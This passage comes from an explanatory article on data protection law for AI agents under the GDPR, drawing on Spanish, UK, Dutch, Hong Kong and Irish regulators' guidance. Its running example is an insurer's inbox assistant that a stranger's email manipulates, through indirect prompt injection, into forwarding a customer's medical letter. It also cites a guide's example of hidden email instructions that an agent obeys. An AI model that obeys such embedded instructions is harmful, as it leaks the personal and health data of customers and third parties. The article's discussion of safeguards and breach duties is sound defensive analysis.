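An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. In the assessment, the organisation describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them. If the risk would still be high after those measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before it begins.

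According to the AEPD, whether an agent needs an assessment depends on the task. The same product might need one for handling medical claims but not for booking meeting rooms. An organisation that has already assessed a task should review that assessment before giving the task to an agent. For finding risks, the AEPD recommends LIINE4DU, its own checklist of threats, which includes linking data about a person, identifying someone, disclosure and deception.

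### Automated decisions: Article 22

People have a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The law restricts such decisions further when they use health data.

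Much of what agents do falls outside this article. The AEPD's example is an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries that match their interests. An inbox assistant that sorts claims would probably fall outside it too, but one that rejects claims would be covered. Having an employee sign each rejection helps only if the employee actually judges the case. The AEPD therefore asks whether the reviewer has the skill and independence to disagree, and recommends regular audits of how well the review works. It also suggests a second reviewer for decisions that greatly affect people's rights.

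Sending an email is usually not a decision under Article 22, even when the email discloses a diagnosis. The AEPD says that the organisation must deal with such actions through its general risk management, including ways to reverse them where possible. Article 22 therefore offers little protection against a manipulated agent that leaks data, so protection has to come from the duties on minimisation, design and security.

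### Expecting failure, and not blaming the user

The AEPD argues that errors become more likely as systems become more complex, until an organisation has to "assume the certainty that these will occur". By its count, organisations in Spain notified each citizen of four data breaches on average in 2025. It asks designers to limit the harm from failures and to prepare a response plan. The plan should cover who does what when an agent goes wrong, with what resources, and how the organisation will tell the people affected.

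This instruction makes the duty stricter, though it could sound like an excuse. A company that expects its agent to be fooled can't defend its design by saying the model normally refuses such requests. It has to explain what would have happened if the model had obeyed.

The AEPD also warns that after a failure, organisations will want to blame the person supervising the agent. It wants supervisors and users to have clear but limited responsibilities, and says that neither group can replace the controller's own care in choosing and designing the system. Given Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, an employer who shows its staff hundreds of them can predict that staff will approve a bad one.

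### A leaked letter: who is responsible

Suppose a Spanish travel insurer uses an inbox assistant to handle claims. A customer sends a medical letter to support her claim. A stranger then sends an email that gets the assistant to forward the letter to an outside address.

The insurer is the controller, because it decided to process claims and chose the assistant to do it. The company that supplies the assistant is normally a processor, which handles the data on the insurer's behalf and under its instructions. If the supplier uses another company's model, that company would normally be a processor further down the chain. The AEPD wants the insurer to document every service that receives data and the role of each. If the supplier also uses the letters to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use, because it is pursuing its own purpose.

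The agent has no legal responsibility. The ICO writes that agents are not legal entities and that nobody should treat them as such, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. It adds that suppliers should make sure a product suits the customer's task before selling it. The insurer might therefore have a claim against the supplier under their contract, but it would still be responsible to its own customer.

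### What the insurer has to show

In a 2023 case about hackers who broke into Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach alone does not prove that security was inadequate. But the court put the burden of proof on the controller, here the insurer, which would have to show that its safeguards suited the risk. The insurer also couldn't escape a claim for compensation merely because a criminal caused the harm.

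Arguing that nobody could have foreseen the attack would probably fail. Researchers described indirect injection in 2023, and the AEPD's guide includes an email with hidden instructions that an agent obeys while summarising it. The more useful evidence would be records from before the leak:

- the impact assessment, with manipulation among the risks
- a map of the data the assistant could reach, and the reason for each permission
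- results of attacks on the finished system, not only the model vendor's scores
- the rule for attachments going to new recipients, and the log entry showing what it did.

Articles 25 and 32 let a company take cost and the state of the art into account, so the insurer might reasonably decide against a research system as expensive to run as CaMeL. It would find it much harder to explain why it didn't hold back medical attachments addressed to unknown recipients, since that takes only a few lines of code.

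### Who must be told, and by when

Articles 33 and 34 cover personal data breaches, which include wrongful changes and losses as well as leaks. If a manipulated agent deleted the customer's claim, that would be a breach.

| Who must learn of it | When the duty applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer, from its supplier | If the supplier discovers the breach | Without undue delay |
| The AEPD, from the insurer | Unless a risk to people is unlikely | Without undue delay, and within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible |
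| The customer, from the insurer | If the risk to her is high | Without undue delay |
| Other people named in the letter | If the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |

The 72 hours begin when an organisation becomes aware of the breach. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, that means when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the insurer gets an alert at five on Friday afternoon and confirms from its logs at seven that a medical letter went out, it has until seven on Monday evening, because weekends count. If it doesn't yet know how many letters went out, it can report what it knows and send the rest later.

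The insurer should assume the risk is high, because a thief has the customer's health data. It has to tell her in plain language what happened, what the consequences could be, what the insurer is doing in response and whom to contact. If the letter mentions that her brother has a hereditary disease, the insurer has to assess the risk to him separately. If the letter is instead emailed by accident to another hospital, which promptly deletes it, she might not need to be notified. The insurer must record every breach, including those it doesn't report.

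According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), EU governments want to lengthen these deadlines and revise which breaches organisations have to report, but no duty has changed yet. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, a post of 14 September 2026, describes the first breach report the regulator received that involved an AI agent. The attacker's agent searched for weaknesses, logged in, changed personal data and opened invoices. The agent was a criminal's tool, not a manipulated assistant, and the account comes from the victim's report, which the AEPD still had to analyse. Regulators can also act before any harm occurs. The same month, the AEPD warned a company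 about an AI tool it might use to screen CVs, according to AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026).

### How other regulators approach agents

The ICO published its analysis before the AEPD did, as Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* notes, and the two are similar. The ICO pays more attention to future systems. It worries that employees will create agents for a single job and discard them before the company's data protection officer knows they exist. It also points out that an agent can infer health data that nobody gave it, and that the organisation needs a legal basis for using such inferences.

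The Dutch regulator was much blunter. On 12 February 2026 it warned against OpenClaw and similar open-source agents because of the risk of data breaches and account takeovers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse*. MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it told people and companies to keep such tools off sensitive systems. The regulator also reminded organisations of its GDPR powers, which include fines, surprise inspections and orders to suspend processing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*. This doesn't really contradict the AEPD's view that irrational rejection of agents can be harmful. The Dutch warning was about experimental software that users give full access to their computers, and such a setup would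 also fail most of the AEPD's tests.

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner issued guidance for organisations on 25 August 2026, under Hong Kong law. The announcement, PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026), lists extensive access, inaccurate data and function creep (the gradual use of data for new purposes) among the risks. Its nine recommendations include clear rules limiting the data and systems an agent may access for a specific purpose. For accuracy, it suggests human review and having the model reason step by step, though such reasoning wouldn't protect an agent that starts from a false address supplied by a stranger.

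In October the AEPD published *Cuidado con lo que le confías*, ten pieces of advice for individual users. It says that no measure completely removes the risk of hidden instructions, so the best protection is to limit what a deceived agent can do. It advises people to avoid requests such as "summarise my new emails and reply to everyone", or at least to require confirmation before anything is sent. It adds that limits written into a request guide the agent but do not replace permissions.

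Some of this advice is hard for ordinary people to follow. The AEPD reminds users that they may be responsible for what they allow an agent to do, and tells them to read carefully what they approve. The ICO doubts that members of the public have the knowledge to govern such systems without help, and it seems right. According to *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026), the AEPD also expects providers to offer understandable permissions, an activity history, an immediate stop, and a way to manage and delete memory, among other things.

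### The people on the other side of the conversation

In its October advice, the AEPD reminds users that their own permission doesn't let them do whatever they like with other people's data. It asks them to consider who else appears in a data source before they connect it, and not to use an agent to gather or infer sensitive facts about other people.

The law protects a user's correspondents less when the user is a private individual. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so a woman who connects her own mailbox to an assistant usually has no duties under it towards her friends, though the company that provides the assistant does. The exemption doesn't cover use at work, where the employer needs a legal basis for handling every correspondent's data, plus a further exception if the data concerns health. Hennis reports that the AEPD tells employees to use only the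 assistants their organisation has authorised, and never to connect work email to a personal AI account.

Correspondents also have a right to be informed: an organisation that gets personal data from someone else generally has to tell the people concerned within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. An insurer could add a line about its assistant to its privacy notice and emails, but it could hardly write to every relative mentioned in a medical letter. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know that an organisation is using their data and so can't exercise their rights.

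Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads EU supervision of several global technology companies, addressed this in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* on 4 December 2026. It said that connecting an agent to private messages gives the agent access to personal data on an unprecedented scale, and that the other people in those conversations probably don't know. Several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR, and the companies have now promised not to do it.

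The statement is only about training, and in it the commission doesn't say that an agent breaks the law by reading a private message to answer its user. The promises not to train on personal data prevent one further copy from being made, but they don't protect against manipulation, because an agent can leak a letter that no model was trained on. The commission says it and its European counterparts are still examining other data protection issues with agents.

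### Does the GDPR fit agents at all?

The AEPD and the ICO both think data protection law applies when an organisation uses an AI agent, because the law regulates organisations and what they do with data, whatever tools they use. An agent may choose its own steps, as a human assistant does, but in both cases the employer sets the purpose and is responsible for the result. The ICO accepts that developers and companies won't fully control how an agent behaves, but says they still control "whether to deploy those systems or not" and how much risk to take.

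Others see a fundamental mismatch between the GDPR, which expects an organisation to say in advance what data it will use and why, and general assistants, which people want because they can't predict what they will ask. Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted agents to have wide access from the start, so they could learn and give more personal results. The ICO expects that open-ended agents will make it harder to comply with data minimisation. Rights also become harder to use. If an agent picks up a false statement about a tenant and passes it to other systems, the tenant may never find out where the error started.

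The comparison with a human assistant is also weaker than the AEPD suggests. A secretary who hears about a colleague's illness doesn't normally send the conversation to an outside company's servers, or store it where a stranger could retrieve it by sending an email. An outside travel agency has its own legal duties and can refuse a suspicious request. The comparison helps identify the purpose and legal basis for processing data, but it is little help in understanding how an attacker could exploit the agent.

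The case for the existing law is stronger when the problem is manipulation. Articles 25 and 32 require protection that suits the risk, whether the attacker uses stolen code or a polite email. Nearly every effective measure against injection, from narrow permissions to blocked outgoing channels, also helps an organisation comply with these articles. A general assistant could comply with the purpose rule too if it determined the purpose and permissions separately for each request, as Progent tries to do.

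The mismatch exists for third parties, whose protection relies on notices they will rarely see and on rights they can use only if they know about the agent. Better security would make a leak of their letters less likely, but it wouldn't give them any say in whether an agent reads the letters.
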